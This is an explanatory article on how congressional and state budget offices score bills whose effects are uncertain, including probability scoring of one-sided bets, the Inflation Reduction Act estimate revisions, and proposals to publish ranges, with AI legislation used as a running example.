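# How legislative budget offices score technologies whose effects they cannot estimate

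## What is a budget score, and who produces it?

A budget score, or cost estimate, is a budget office's estimate of how a bill would change government spending and revenue compared with current law. In the United States Congress, the nonpartisan Congressional Budget Office (CBO) scores most bills, and the nonpartisan staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation (JCT) scores changes to the tax code. State legislatures use a similar document called a fiscal note. Legislators usually have the score when they vote, and some congressional rules can stop a bill whose score is too high.

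Scoring works best when the government has a long record to use. Social Security, the federal pension programme, has a stable number of participants and well-defined benefits, so analysts can project its costs fairly well. New technologies have no such record, and in a primer on the uncertainty in its estimates, CBO (2025) lists them among the cases where data are limited. An office scoring a bill on artificial intelligence (AI) may give a middle estimate, an expected value (the average of all possible outcomes, weighted by probability), a range, a note that the cost is optional, or no number. The choice matters because a zero can mean either that a bill costs nothing or that nobody could estimate its possible costs.

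### The Budget Act and the tax staff

Congress set up CBO through the Congressional Budget Act of 1974 to have an alternative to figures from the president's Office of Management and Budget. CBO has about 270 staff, most of them economists or policy analysts, and makes no policy recommendations, according to the agency's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (2026).

Section 402 of the act (2 U.S.C. 653) requires CBO's director to estimate, "to the extent practicable", the cost of every bill that a committee reports (approves and sends to the full House or Senate). The director must cover the fiscal year in which the bill takes effect and the next four years, and explain the basis for the estimate. This requirement doesn't apply to the yearly funding bills from the two Appropriations Committees. CBO tallies the effects of those bills separately.

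CBO usually scores a bill when a committee approves it, so a bill that no committee approves may never get a public score. CBO's analysts also answer thousands of informal requests a year from committees and members who are still drafting bills, but they keep those early figures confidential until the proposal is public. Hadley (2018), then CBO's deputy director, testified in *The Congressional Budget Office's Baseline Projections and Cost Estimates* that CBO had scored more than 95 percent of the bills committees approved over the previous decade. CBO issued 740 estimates in 2017 and now publishes about a thousand a year.

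The U.S. Code's chapter *Congressional Budget Office* (2024) requires CBO to use only JCT's estimates for income, estate and gift, excise and payroll taxes. CBO estimates most other revenue, such as customs duties and fines. Some bills need estimates from both staffs. For the 2022 reconciliation bill (a budget bill that moves under expedited procedures), JCT estimated the clean energy tax credits and CBO estimated the clean energy grants. According to the Joint Committee on Taxation's *Overview of Revenue Estimating Responsibilities*, its economists build their models mainly on samples of tax returns and allow for how taxpayers would respond to a change, for instance by shifting the date of a transaction.

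### The baseline

A score is a subtraction. For each year, the analyst takes what the government would spend or collect if the bill became law, and subtracts what it would spend or collect otherwise:

score = (spending or revenue with the bill) − (spending or revenue under current law)

For direct spending and revenue, the second term comes from the baseline, which is CBO's projection for the current fiscal year and the next ten. CBO makes this projection by assuming that current laws generally stay in place. Hadley told the House Budget Committee that the baseline is a neutral benchmark, not a prediction of budget outcomes.

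A bill can score at or near zero because the baseline already includes its spending. A 1985 law requires CBO to assume that certain expiring programmes with current-year outlays above $50 million will continue. A bill to extend one of them therefore scores as zero, even though the programme keeps spending money. CBO also assigns no significant cost to a bill that orders an agency to do something CBO thinks the agency would do anyway. For some other expiring provisions, CBO assumes that they will end as scheduled. The National Taxpayers Union, in *Further Improving CBO's Cost Estimate Reports*, objects that this often makes the baseline inaccurate, because Congress routinely extends many health programmes and tax breaks that are due to expire.

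An error in the baseline carries over into the score, however well the analyst understands the bill. CBO gives the example of a 2024 farm bill that would have capped growth in the cost of the food basket used to set federal food-aid benefits. CBO expected the Department of Agriculture to raise that cost after reviews in 2027 and 2032, so the estimated effect of the cap depended on increases that had not happened yet. A fast-moving technology makes it harder to project spending both with and without the bill. To score a bill that required agencies to buy AI software, an analyst would have to estimate what the software will cost and how much of it the agencies would have bought without the bill.

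In a conventional estimate, analysts count people's reactions to a bill, such as how many would claim a new benefit, but hold the size of the economy fixed. They add the budget effects of a larger or smaller economy only in the limited cases where Congress asks for them, in what CBO calls dynamic analysis. If a research bill sped up economic growth, a conventional score would leave out the extra tax revenue.

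### The lines of a cost estimate

The first line of a typical estimate shows direct spending, which CBO also calls mandatory spending. This is federal spending that a law causes without a further yearly appropriation, such as spending on Medicare and student loans. CBO shows direct spending and revenues over ten years. It reports direct spending both as budget authority (the power to commit money) and as outlays (the money the Treasury pays out). The change in direct spending minus the change in revenues is the bill's effect on the deficit.

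When spending is subject to appropriation, a bill authorises an activity, but Congress has to provide the money in a later appropriation act. CBO usually shows five years of costs and assumes that Congress will provide the money. If the bill specifies an amount, CBO uses it. If the bill authorises "such sums as may be necessary", or only gives an agency a task, CBO estimates what the task would cost. A bill that told an agency to write a testing standard for AI systems would have a cost in this category even if it provided no money, because the staff who wrote the standard could not spend that time on their other duties.

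CBO explains in its answers to common questions that it measures this line against what Congress has already appropriated or authorised, which for most programmes is nothing in future years. Renewing a programme at its old budget therefore looks like new spending.

The estimate also includes a statement on mandates, the duties that a federal law imposes on private parties or on state, local or tribal governments. CBO reports whether the direct cost of complying would exceed thresholds that Congress set in the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995. The U.S. Code's *Duties of Director; statements on bills and joint resolutions* requires a director who finds a reasonable estimate infeasible to say so and give the reasons. For mandates on other governments, the missing estimate also exposes the bill to a point of order, a formal objection that considering the bill would break a rule.

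CBO may also discuss effects that fall after the ten-year period or outside the scoring rules, either in numbers or in words, so it can warn of an effect in a cost estimate without putting a figure on it. When the House takes up a bill under suspension of the rules, an expedited procedure, CBO provides information only on direct spending and revenues.

### Why the budget rules need a single number

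The House and Senate set spending and revenue targets in a budget resolution, which gives each committee a dollar allocation. If a bill's direct spending would exceed the allocation, a member can raise a point of order. Under the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010, new laws on direct spending and revenue can trigger automatic cuts elsewhere if they cumulatively raise the deficit.

Both procedures compare one number with another, so an estimate of "between zero and $4 billion" does not settle whether a bill exceeds a $1 billion limit. CBO therefore publishes point estimates, which are single figures that it places near the middle of the likely outcomes. Hadley described the practice as point estimates "rather than only ranges", so CBO can also publish a range. The instruction to JCT appears stricter, because budget resolutions require it to present one dollar figure and not a range.

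CBO does not enforce these rules. Its scores are advisory, and the Budget Committees decide which estimates count for points of order. In practice, Congress generally relies on figures from CBO and JCT, as the Congressional Research Service found in *Dynamic Scoring in the Congressional Budget Process* (2022).

Budgetary points of order and pay-as-you-go procedures generally do not apply to a bill that only authorises a new programme, however large, because the spending is subject to appropriation and Congress still has to vote the money. A small amount of direct spending can therefore cause a technology bill more procedural trouble than a large authorisation.

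### Fiscal notes and regulatory impact assessments

A fiscal note is the state-level equivalent of a federal cost estimate. In some states a legislative fiscal office writes it, and in others the executive branch does, often from figures that the affected agencies send in. States differ widely in how many years the note covers and whether it covers local governments.

Regulators use a different document, the regulatory impact assessment, which analyzes the costs and benefits of a proposed rule or law for society as a whole. In the United States, federal agencies prepare one for their most important rules, and the Office of Management and Budget reviews it.

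| Document | What it counts | For whom | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBO cost estimate | Federal spending and revenue, with a separate statement on the cost of mandates | Congress | Ten years for direct spending and revenue; usually five for spending subject to appropriation and for mandates |
| State fiscal note | State spending and revenue, and in many states local governments' too | The state legislature | Varies by state, often the next few budget years |
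| Regulatory impact assessment | Costs and benefits to society, whoever bears them | The agency, its reviewers and the public | Long enough to cover the rule's important effects |

A budget score covers only government money, unlike an impact assessment, which covers effects on society. For example, the score of a bill that pays to restore coastal wetlands, which reduce flooding, includes the cost of the work. An impact assessment would also include the houses protected from flooding. The score may omit even the federal savings on disaster relief. In 2022, CBO wrote that it had "no basis for estimating future savings" from such projects, and added that the savings might matter less than the other benefits.

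CBO would treat a bill requiring safety tests for AI systems in much the same way. The score would include the salaries of the officials who run the programme, and the mandate statement would cover the developers' costs. Neither would count the harm from an accident that the tests might prevent, except for costs to the Treasury, and then only if CBO could estimate how likely the accident was.

The U.S. Code's *Duties of Congressional committees* requires an assessment of the costs and benefits of mandates in a bill. The committee that reports the bill makes this assessment and must include numbers only "if practicable".

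### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Budget offices tend to use "uncertainty" for everything they cannot predict. Economists and decision theorists draw finer distinctions, which matter here because a method that works for one kind of ignorance can fail for another.

The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), used the word risk only for cases where people can work out the probabilities, either by reasoning, as with dice, or from a record of many similar events. Spills of hazardous materials from trucks and trains come close to this, because analysts can use data to estimate how often they happen and what they cost on average. For the Railway Safety Act of 2023, a bill that would have created a fund to reimburse communities for their response to such spills, CBO used Department of Transportation data to estimate about 80 incidents a year at an average response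 cost of about $230,000, or roughly $18 million a year in total. Most spills would probably cost less than the average and the worst several times more, and CBO warned that rare spills are hard to predict.

Uncertainty, in Knight's sense, applies to events too unusual to group with others, so there are no past cases from which to calculate a probability. For example, someone may build a quantum computer within the next ten years that can break the encryption many agencies still use. People can describe this event and see why it would be expensive, since agencies would have to replace their systems in a hurry, but they cannot calculate how likely it is.

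An expert can still offer a personal probability. The statistician Leonard Savage argued that anyone whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if they had one, and on that view Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty matters much less. The distinction still matters in practice to a budget office, because members of Congress can check a frequency against the accident records but have no similar way to check an expert's judgement.

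Deep uncertainty exists when experts cannot agree on the possible outcomes, their probabilities or the model that links causes to effects. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, helped to establish the term in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), and their definition also included disagreement about how to value the outcomes. For example, experts disagree about how AI systems that can do most office work would affect the federal budget. One economist may treat such systems as tools that make workers more productive, which would raise wages and payroll tax receipts. Another may treat them as replacements for workers, which would move income from wages to profits and raise spending on unemployment benefits. To average the two forecasts, an office would have to decide how much weight to give each, and the experts disagree about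 that too.

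## How does the CBO turn an uncertain effect into one number?

A CBO point estimate generally reflects "the middle of the distribution of the most likely budgetary outcomes", according to CBO's 2025 primer on uncertainty. To find that middle, an analyst needs some idea of what could happen and how likely each outcome is. CBO's analysts use different methods for different bills, and the method can determine whether a rare but expensive outcome affects the score.

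In the primer, CBO names six common sources of uncertainty. A bill on a new technology can involve any of them.

| Source of uncertainty | How it could arise with a new technology |
|---|---|
| Broad legislative language | A bill tells an agency to make sure that AI systems are safe and leaves the method to the agency |
| Insufficient data or research | The technology is too new to have a record of costs or failures |
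| Behavioural responses | Hospitals may or may not claim a subsidy for a tool that came out last year |
| Budget projections under current law | Agencies might buy the technology even without the bill |
| Varied eligible population | A bill offers retraining to people who lost their jobs to AI, but the cause of a job loss is often unclear |
| Dependence on a future event | The government pays only if a system causes an accident |

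The shortage of data makes the other sources of uncertainty harder to deal with. Analysts can often work around gaps in the records of an old industry. A 2019 bill would have charged a royalty on gold, silver, copper and similar minerals from federal land, where the government has no full record of production. CBO based its estimate on a report on gold in Nevada, national production figures and maps of mines. Another 2019 bill extended benefits to more veterans who had served in the seas near Vietnam. CBO started with the Defense Department's count of those veterans, then estimated how many were still alive and had an illness that the government links to the herbicide Agent Orange. An analyst scoring the retraining bill in the table would have to decide which job losses AI had caused before counting workers.

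### Three routes to a figure

Sometimes CBO predicts what an agency will do and estimates the cost of that. The Rebuild America's Schools Act of 2019 would have required the Department of Education to study the physical condition of all public schools. The department could have sent inspectors to many schools, or it could have gathered existing information and inspected only a sample. CBO consulted experts, concluded that the department would probably use a sample, and based its estimate on that. The estimate would have been higher if CBO had expected inspectors to visit many schools. As CBO describes it, the figure was the cost of the more likely study, not a weighted average of the two.

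The same approach can produce a score near zero. Another bill from 2019 would have clarified that the Indian Health Service must treat Native Americans in tribal and federal Indian Affairs jails, wherever they normally live. The service thought the bill could require more clinic hours and staff. CBO thought it would only clear up some confusion about which clinic had to treat whom, and estimated no significant cost. If the service was right, the score was too low because CBO had misread the bill, an error that better data would not have prevented.

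Predictions of this kind are more reliable when an agency is already doing the work. When CBO (2023) scored H.R. 542, a bill on veterans' care, the Department of Veterans Affairs already had agreements with some providers of elderly care in four of ten places. CBO expected agreements in the other six and used past enrolment to project how many more veterans would join. An agency writing its first safety standard for AI has no similar past data for CBO to use.

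When many people or governments each make their own decision, CBO can estimate how the whole group will divide. The Affordable Care Act required states to offer Medicaid, the health programme for people with low incomes, to most adults with incomes up to 138 percent of the federal poverty guidelines. In 2012 the Supreme Court effectively made this expansion optional. CBO then estimated what share of the affected people lived in states that would expand fully, not expand, or do something in between, without forecasting each state's decision. To set those shares, the analysts looked at how states had used earlier options in Medicaid and at what each state stood to gain or lose.

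With this method, a wrong guess about one state can offset an opposite mistake about another. CBO did something similar for a bill that gave military recruits longer to decide whether to pay into an education benefit, estimating that 75 percent would pay. Errors would be much less likely to cancel out in an estimate for a subsidy that only three or four large AI developers could claim, because one company's decision could change the total.

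For the rail-spill fund in the Railway Safety Act, CBO multiplied the frequency of spills by their average cost to get $18.4 million a year. An estimate based on a typical spill would have been lower, because a few severe spills raise the average.

### What "the middle" can mean

Most spill costs are small, and a few are very large. When outcomes are skewed like this, "the middle" can refer to quite different numbers. The mode is the most likely value, the median has half of the probability on either side, and the mean is the expected value.

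Suppose that a bill commits the government to compensate patients if a new AI diagnostic tool harms them in veterans' hospitals. Suppose also that analysts have somehow agreed on the chances:

| Total cost | Probability | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 40% | $0 |
| $10 million | 35% | $3.5 million |
| $40 million | 20% | $8 million |
| $1 billion | 5% | $50 million |

The most likely cost is zero, the median is $10 million and the mean is $61.5 million. If the worst case cost $4 billion instead of $1 billion, the mean would rise to $211.5 million. The median and the most likely cost would not change, so a legislator who saw only the median would not know that the worst case had become more expensive.

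CBO's descriptions of its practice do not settle whether its estimate is a median or a mean. The primer's wording suggests a median, though the phrase "most likely" could lead an analyst to drop the 5 percent case before looking for the middle. Elsewhere CBO gives its goal as "the middle of the distribution of possible outcomes", which also suggests a median but keeps the unlikely cases in. According to CBO's *Measuring the Cost of Government Activities That Involve Financial Risk*, however, the estimated cost of most government activities is based on their average projected effect on cash flows, which is a mean. The choice hardly matters for most bills, because the possible errors in each direction are about the same size. For the hospital bill, the median would give a score of $10 million and the mean would give $61.5 million.

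The mean has an advantage over the median for budget totals because the mean costs of individual laws add up to the mean of their total cost, which isn't generally true of medians. Suppose Congress passes 20 laws, each with a 5 percent chance of costing $1 billion and otherwise costing nothing. The median cost of each law is zero, so the medians add up to zero. But the expected total is $1 billion and, if the risks are independent, there is a 64 percent chance that the government will have to pay for at least one law.

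However, the mean can depend heavily on the probability that analysts know least about. If the chance of the $1 billion case in the hospital example were 1 percent instead of 5, with the other 4 points going to the zero case, the mean would fall from $61.5 million to $21.5 million, while the median would stay at $10 million. An office that distrusts its estimates of rare events therefore has some reason to prefer the median, although the median leaves those events out.

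### One-sided bets

CBO clearly does use the mean for one type of provision, the one-sided bet, which can cost the government money if events turn out one way but saves nothing if they turn out the other way. Many farm programmes are one-sided bets because they pay farmers when prices are low and collect nothing back when prices are high.

Take an invented programme that pays farmers the difference whenever the price of a bushel falls below $4.00. Next year's price could be $3.60, $4.40 or $5.20:

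| Price | Probability | Payment per bushel | Probability × payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.60 | 25% | $0.40 | $0.10 |
| $4.40 | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| $5.20 | 25% | $0 | $0 |

These prices are symmetric, so the mean, the median and the most likely price are all $4.40. An analyst who projects a price of $4.40 and applies the payment rule to it gets a cost of zero. An analyst who works out the payment at each price, and then averages the payments, gets $0.10 a bushel, or $100 million on a billion bushels. With P as the price:

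payment at the average price = max(0, 4.00 − 4.40) = $0

average payment = average of max(0, 4.00 − P) = $0.10

Budget analysts call the second calculation probability scoring. It has to produce a mean, because the median payment and the most likely payment in this example are both zero. The government will never pay the mean in any one year, since it will pay either $400 million or nothing.

The two methods also give different scores for changes to the programme. If a bill raised the trigger to $4.20, the projected price would still be above it, so the central projection would again give a score of zero. Under probability scoring, the expected payment would rise to $0.15 a bushel and the bill would cost $50 million, while a bill that lowered the trigger to $3.50 would save $100 million.

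Congress faced this choice in the farm bill debate of 1995–96. The government lends to farmers at a set rate per bushel, with the crop as security, and can lose money if the market price falls below that rate. *Calling the One-Sided Bet* (Jagger and Hull 1997) recounts that CBO's baseline prices were so far above the loan rates that changing the rates made little difference to a standard score. Congress could have promised farmers more protection at almost no official cost. CBO's analysts therefore developed systematic techniques for probability scoring, under which higher loan rates cost money and lower ones saved it.

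In the final bill, Congress capped future loan rates for grains and cotton for the first time since it introduced formulas based on average prices in 1986. Congressional staff told CBO that Congress probably would not have capped the rates without the savings in the score, and might well have raised them if the score had shown no cost. Participants' opinions about what would have happened otherwise can't prove that the method caused the caps, but these opinions fit the incentives, because a committee can use a scored saving to pay for something else.

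Beider's CBO memorandum *Estimating the Costs of One-Sided Bets* (1999) explained how the agency analyzes proposals with "asymmetric uncertainties". CBO kept the method in *Estimating the Cost of One-Sided Bets* (2020), which covers proposals whose cost depends on whether some uncertain quantity reaches a trigger level. For these proposals, analysts consider a range of outcomes and their probabilities.

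CBO's *USDA Farm Programs* (2026), the current baseline for farm spending, shows the effect. A programme called Price Loss Coverage pays farmers when a crop's average price for the year falls below a trigger price. CBO projects a price above the trigger for every corn crop from 2028 to 2034. In 2028, it projects $4.15 a bushel against a trigger of $4.10. But it still projects payments of more than $2 billion for each of those crops, or about $15.4 billion in all. The trigger for corn loans is much lower, at $2.42, and CBO projects only $3 million to $22 million a year for those loans in fiscal years 2030 to 2036, which is consistent with a small chance of a very large fall in prices.

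Coppess (2023), in *Farm Bill 2023*, found the same pattern in an earlier baseline. CBO then expected the 2024 corn crop to sell for $4.50 a bushel, well above the $4.01 trigger, but still projected nearly $1 billion in payments. Coppess, an agricultural policy specialist at the University of Illinois, attributed this to the chance that the actual price would fall below the projection. The actual price was $4.24, and CBO's 2026 tables show no payments for that crop under Price Loss Coverage. One crop is little evidence of whether $1 billion was a good estimate, because payments can't fall below zero and even an accurate expected value can be far from the result in most years. A fair test would compare projected and actual payments over many crops.

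Coppess worried instead about what Congress does with such scores. He roughly estimated that raising the trigger prices in the law by 10 percent would have cost between $16 billion and $28 billion over ten years. Congress would have had to find that money elsewhere, perhaps from conservation programmes that were already turning farmers away, to cover payments that might never come. He called this a gamble, and it would have been one for the farmers waiting for conservation money. But a score of zero would have let Congress make the same promise without finding any money, leaving taxpayers with the risk.

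CBO uses this method for interest rates too. The law caps the rates that students pay on federal loans, but the caps would apply only if the interest rate on ten-year Treasury notes rose above about 6 percent. The rate never rose that high in the projections behind CBO's *Remove the Cap on Interest Rates for Student Loans*, but CBO still estimated that removing all the caps would save $16 billion from 2019 to 2028. It used a Monte Carlo simulation, which generates many possible paths for interest rates, so analysts can see how often the caps would apply and how much the government would lose when they did.

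Even a mean leaves out part of the cost of risk. Some losses tend to come when the economy is weak and money is scarce, so a bad surprise hurts more than an equally large good surprise helps. CBO can account for this with fair-value estimates, which use market prices or approximations of them. On that basis, the saving from removing the caps falls to $12 billion. But the law requires CBO to use the average-based method when it scores changes to federal loan programmes.

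### What probability scoring needs

To score a one-sided bet, an analyst needs a trigger that the law defines clearly and a distribution of possible outcomes with probabilities the analyst can defend. Analysts have both for corn prices and interest rates, because the law gives the trigger as a number or formula and there are long records of prices and rates. CBO also meets agricultural economists every autumn to discuss its forecasts for the main crops, and uses futures prices to forecast oil prices.

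Sometimes the analysts have to build the distribution themselves. In the late 1990s a study group was considering a new benchmark for student-loan interest rates. The alternatives were existing market rates, and the group wanted to know how likely they were to rise above a threshold in the loan programme. CBO built a model to estimate those probabilities and presented it in August 1999.

A bill about AI can meet both conditions. If Congress promised to subsidise data centres whenever electricity cost more than a certain amount, CBO could use the record of electricity prices and treat the bill much like a farm programme. Estimating the number of data centres would be harder, but the price trigger would cause no special difficulty.

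Triggers that depend on the technology's own behaviour are different. If a bill promised federal aid after "a major disruption caused by an AI system", the analyst would first have to guess what officials would count as major. The analyst would also have to guess how officials would decide whether AI was the cause when, for example, a hospital network failed after both a software fault and a human error. Many bills have no automatic trigger and let an agency act if it finds a serious risk. The analyst then has to forecast both the officials' decision and the event that might prompt it.

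Even with a precise trigger, analysts might not know the probabilities. Suppose everyone agreed that a certain kind of AI accident would cost the government $10 billion, but one expert put the chance at 1 percent a year and another at 0.1 percent. The expected cost would be $100 million a year by the first estimate and $10 million by the second. Ten years without an accident would do little to show who was right, because the chance of that is 90 percent if the first expert is correct and 99 percent if the second is. The systems would also have changed during those ten years, so the record might be a poor guide to the next ten. A Monte Carlo simulation would not solve this problem, since its results depend on the probabilities that the analysts put in.

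CBO has estimated the cost of some events with very little historical data, such as terrorist attacks that federal insurance covers. It also discussed uncertainty in its cost estimates during 2025, according to its latest transparency report (CBO 2026). It plans to give a range occasionally, as it told a House member who asked about H.R. 4299, a bill on how Medicare pays for certain drugs (CBO 2026). But discussing uncertainty in words does not change the figure that Congress checks against its budget limits. CBO warns in its primer that the timing or frequency of events without historical data can be especially hard to predict, and the primer offers no method for estimating them.

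## How accurate are the numbers, and should they be ranges?

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 subsidised clean electricity, electric vehicles and battery factories, mainly through tax credits. JCT estimated that the credits would cost $271 billion through 2031. Within two years, official projections for the same period had more than doubled.

### The clean-energy tax credits

According to the Tax Foundation, a tax policy think tank, JCT prepared its estimate faster than usual so that Congress could take up the bill. More time might not have helped much, because most of the credits had no overall cap and their cost depended on how many wind farms and factories companies built and how many households bought electric cars.

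In 2023 the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), a group that campaigns for lower deficits, used JCT's newer estimates to work out revised costs through 2031. These figures come from CRFB's *IRA Energy Provisions Could Cost Two-Thirds More Than Originally Estimated*:

| Tax credits | Original score | 2023 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Energy and electricity | $163 billion | $233 billion |
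| Advanced manufacturing | $31 billion | $133 billion |
| Carbon capture and clean fuels | $25 billion | $51 billion |
| Electric vehicles | $14 billion | $72 billion |

The law also included about $130 billion of direct spending. That estimate didn't change, because Congress had capped most of the spending in dollars.

CRFB blamed the growth in the credits on inflation, strong demand and looser regulations than JCT had expected. The regulations mattered most for electric vehicles. People buying a car for personal use could claim some of the credits only if the car met rules on where it was assembled and where its battery materials came from. According to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *These Tax Expenditures Cost Billions More Than Anticipated*, the Internal Revenue Service decided that businesses were exempt from these rules and could claim credits for vehicles they leased to consumers.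 Drivers could therefore lease a subsidised car that would not have qualified for a credit if they had bought it.

In April 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed stricter limits on vehicle emissions, which would have pushed manufacturers towards electric cars. By early 2024, CBO expected the vehicle credits and the related loss of gasoline tax to cost $173 billion, up from $14 billion, according to CRFB's *IRA Energy Provisions Cost Could Double With New Emissions Rule*. CBO had also added $206 billion to the cost of the other energy credits. The two revisions brought the total to about $636 billion.

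That total included only half of the estimated effect of the emissions rule. As CBO explains in *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026), it typically counts half when an administration has formally proposed a rule but not yet adopted it. CRFB estimated that the whole rule would cost about $200 billion through 2031. The total would therefore have been about $736 billion with the rule and $536 billion without it, so CBO's single figure matched neither outcome.

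Outside estimates varied even more. Bistline, Mehrotra and Wolfram (2023), in *Economic Implications of the Climate Provisions of the Inflation Reduction Act*, used a model of the US energy system to estimate the cost of the credits, with central and high estimates from $780 billion to $1,070 billion. With higher interest rates and technology costs, the estimate was about $240 billion, so JCT's original figure was possible but close to the bottom of their range. The Cato Institute's *The Budgetary Cost of the Inflation Reduction Act's Energy Subsidies* later estimated $936 billion to $1.97 trillion over ten years.

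Some comparisons exaggerate JCT's error because they cover different years. Reuters' *US clean energy tax subsidies to cost $825 billion over 10 years* (2025) reported that CBO's director put the cost at $825 billion in January 2025. The original estimate was about $270 billion, but it covered 2022 to 2031, while the new figure covered 2025 to 2035. CRFB made a similar objection when Goldman Sachs estimated that the law's energy costs had tripled. The bank had used a longer period and also assumed that electric vehicles would make up 70 percent of new car sales by 2030.

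Even over the same years, the estimate could be too low by much more than it could be too high. The vehicle credits could have cost at most $14 billion less than their score, but by 2024 their projected cost, including lost gasoline tax revenue, was $159 billion above it. If analysts score an uncapped subsidy for a new technology at the most likely level of demand, they leave out the chance that the technology will become very popular and the subsidy will cost far more than expected.

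### Estimates for drugs

CBO has also overestimated costs. In 2003 Congress created Medicare Part D, which covers prescription drugs for older and disabled people. CBO expected the program to cost $400 billion from 2006 to 2013, but it cost $353 billion, about 12 percent less, according to the American Action Forum's *CBO Scoring of Preventive Health Measures*. Fewer people joined than CBO expected, and drug spending per person grew more slowly.

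The Inflation Reduction Act then changed Part D by requiring the government to negotiate the prices of some drugs, making manufacturers pay rebates when their prices rose faster than inflation, and redesigning the benefit to cap what patients pay each year. In September 2022, CBO projected that these changes would reduce deficits by $129 billion from 2022 to 2031. In July 2026, CBO reported that it expected them to increase deficits. Negotiation and rebates had saved less than it had estimated, and the redesign had cost much more because people were using more drugs.

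The original estimate of $129 billion in net savings was $159 billion saved through negotiation and rebates, minus $30 billion for the redesign. CRFB's *Part D Costs on the Rise Due to IRA's Benefit Redesign* gives a rough new estimate of $100 billion to $200 billion for the savings and $200 billion to $300 billion for the cost of the redesign. According to Debt Dispatch's *Let The Temporary Medicare Part D Subsidies Expire*, the insurers that run the plans expected their costs per enrollee to rise by 35 percent for 2026, while CBO had expected about 5 percent.

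Both the demand for a new treatment and its medical effects are uncertain. In 2015, CBO made a preliminary analysis of covering anti-obesity drugs under Medicare. It considered how many people would take the drugs and complete the treatment, what the drugs would cost, how much weight patients would lose, how long they would keep it off, and whether the weight loss would reduce other medical spending. The studies it examined found no significant savings after counting the cost of treatment, and CBO concluded that it needed more evidence. Those studies could not cover newer drugs such as semaglutide, which US regulators approved for weight loss in 2021.

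Much of the saving from treatments that last for years or cure a disease, such as gene therapies for sickle cell disease, may come after the ten-year period of a cost estimate. CBO told Congress in 2026 that it subtracts any savings on later care from the government's share of the treatment cost. It also counts the taxes and benefits that follow when patients live longer. If Congress asks and the data are adequate, it can convert these effects into a present value, a single sum equivalent to a series of future payments.

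### Why Congress can check so few scores

CBO regularly reviews the accuracy of its projections for the whole budget. For fiscal year 2025, it found that its June 2024 projections had underestimated revenues by 6 percent and spending by 2 percent. But errors for different programmes can cancel out in a total, so an accurate projection for the whole budget is weak evidence that the score for one technology is accurate. CBO's reviews do not always examine particular laws, according to the National Taxpayers Union Foundation's *New Legislation Seeks Greater Accountability for CBO's Estimates*.

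Most bills never become law, so their scores can't be checked against actual results. When a bill does pass, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. CBO's *Business Tax Credits for Wind and Solar Power* estimates that investment in wind and solar power from 2024 to 2026 would have been about one-third lower without the credits. Tax returns can show how much companies claimed, but not what they would have built without the credits.

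Later decisions also change the cost of a law. To rescore the whole Inflation Reduction Act, CRFB would have had to decide which costs came from the act and which from later regulations. In 2025 Congress repealed or phased out many of the energy credits, so nobody will be able to judge the accuracy of the original score from their actual cost through 2031.

Sometimes agencies don't collect the data needed to check an estimate. The Inflation Reduction Act gave the IRS money to enforce the tax code, and CBO estimated that this would bring in $7.1 billion by the end of fiscal year 2024. Representative Andrew Clyde told CBO that collections were only $1.3 billion, or 18 percent of the estimate. CBO replied that the $1.3 billion came from a few specific projects, such as pursuing rich people who had not filed tax returns, and that the IRS had not tracked everything it collected with the new money.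 CBO had already lowered its projections, partly because the IRS was slow to hire and train auditors.

A score can be close in total even when its parts are wrong. In 2010, CBO projected that the Affordable Care Act's Medicaid expansion would add 16 million people by 2019, and the expansion had enrolled about 15 million by then. But CBO had assumed that every state would take part. Only about three-fifths did, and they enrolled far more people per state than CBO had expected.

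Representative Andy Barr's CBO Scoring Accountability Act (H.R. 2666) would require CBO to compare its estimates for major laws with their actual effects, and to explain to Congress any difference of more than 10 percent. The bill would also require agencies to supply data, which might have settled the dispute about the IRS. Neither requirement would show what would have happened without the law.

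### Manski's case for ranges

The economist Charles Manski argued in a 2011 article, "Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude", that CBO should publish ranges. He summarised the case in a column for the economic policy website VoxEU.

Manski begins by noting that CBO gives Congress exact figures for laws with complicated effects. In March 2010, CBO told the Speaker of the House that two health care bills would reduce deficits by $138 billion over ten years, but its letter gave no measure of uncertainty. Since then, CBO has begun to list the main areas of uncertainty on the first page of its cost estimates, as the National Taxpayers Union noted with approval. These lists explain why a figure might be wrong, but usually not by how much.

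Manski's next premise is that nobody can forecast the effects of such laws precisely. Major bills change many people's incentives at once, economists have had limited success in predicting how people respond, and CBO has little time. He quotes the economist Alan Auerbach, who wrote in 1996 that many revenue estimates were so uncertain that a forecaster could honestly double or halve them.

For the clean-energy credits, Auerbach's rule would have given a range of about $136 billion to $542 billion. The 2023 estimate of about $528 billion is just inside that range, but the 2024 estimate of $636 billion is above it. For the vehicle credits, the range would have been $7 billion to $28 billion, far below even the 2023 estimate of $72 billion. The rule also fails for the Part D changes, which would still have reduced deficits by about $20 billion with half the expected savings and twice the expected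 cost of the redesign. But these are well-known misses, and Auerbach's range may be wide enough for many ordinary bills.

Manski argues that Congress and the media treat uncertain scores as facts. He calls such figures "conventional certitudes", predictions that people generally accept as true but that may be false. He worried that some group in Congress or the media would eventually expose the scores' weakness and damage CBO's reputation, so he wanted CBO to admit the uncertainty first.

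This part of his argument is a prediction about politics, and the dispute over Part D only partly supports it. In May 2026, three House committee chairmen demanded that CBO explain why its spending projections had risen so much. But when CBO answered, one of them, Ways and Means chairman Jason Smith, blamed the law rather than the forecasters. He said in the committee's *CBO Confirms Democrats' Inflation Expansion Act Raised Costs for Seniors, Taxpayers* (2026) that the law had increased costs by an additional $700 billion.

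Manski proposes that CBO publish a low and a high score for each bill, which analysts would calculate by varying their main assumptions. For a subsidy for electric cars, they might calculate the cost with slow sales and again with fast sales. The range would not be a confidence interval, which statisticians calculate from variation in data, because most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing which assumptions are realistic.

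### Objections to ranges

CBO could publish ranges and still give Congress the single number its budget rules require. Under Manski's proposal, CBO could keep publishing a point estimate, using some convention to place it within the range. CBO already projects a range of outcomes when it uses complex models, according to the National Taxpayers Union, so publishing ranges in those cases might take little extra work. However, points of order would still depend on the point estimate, so a bill with a small point estimate and a very large upper bound would pass the same tests as before.

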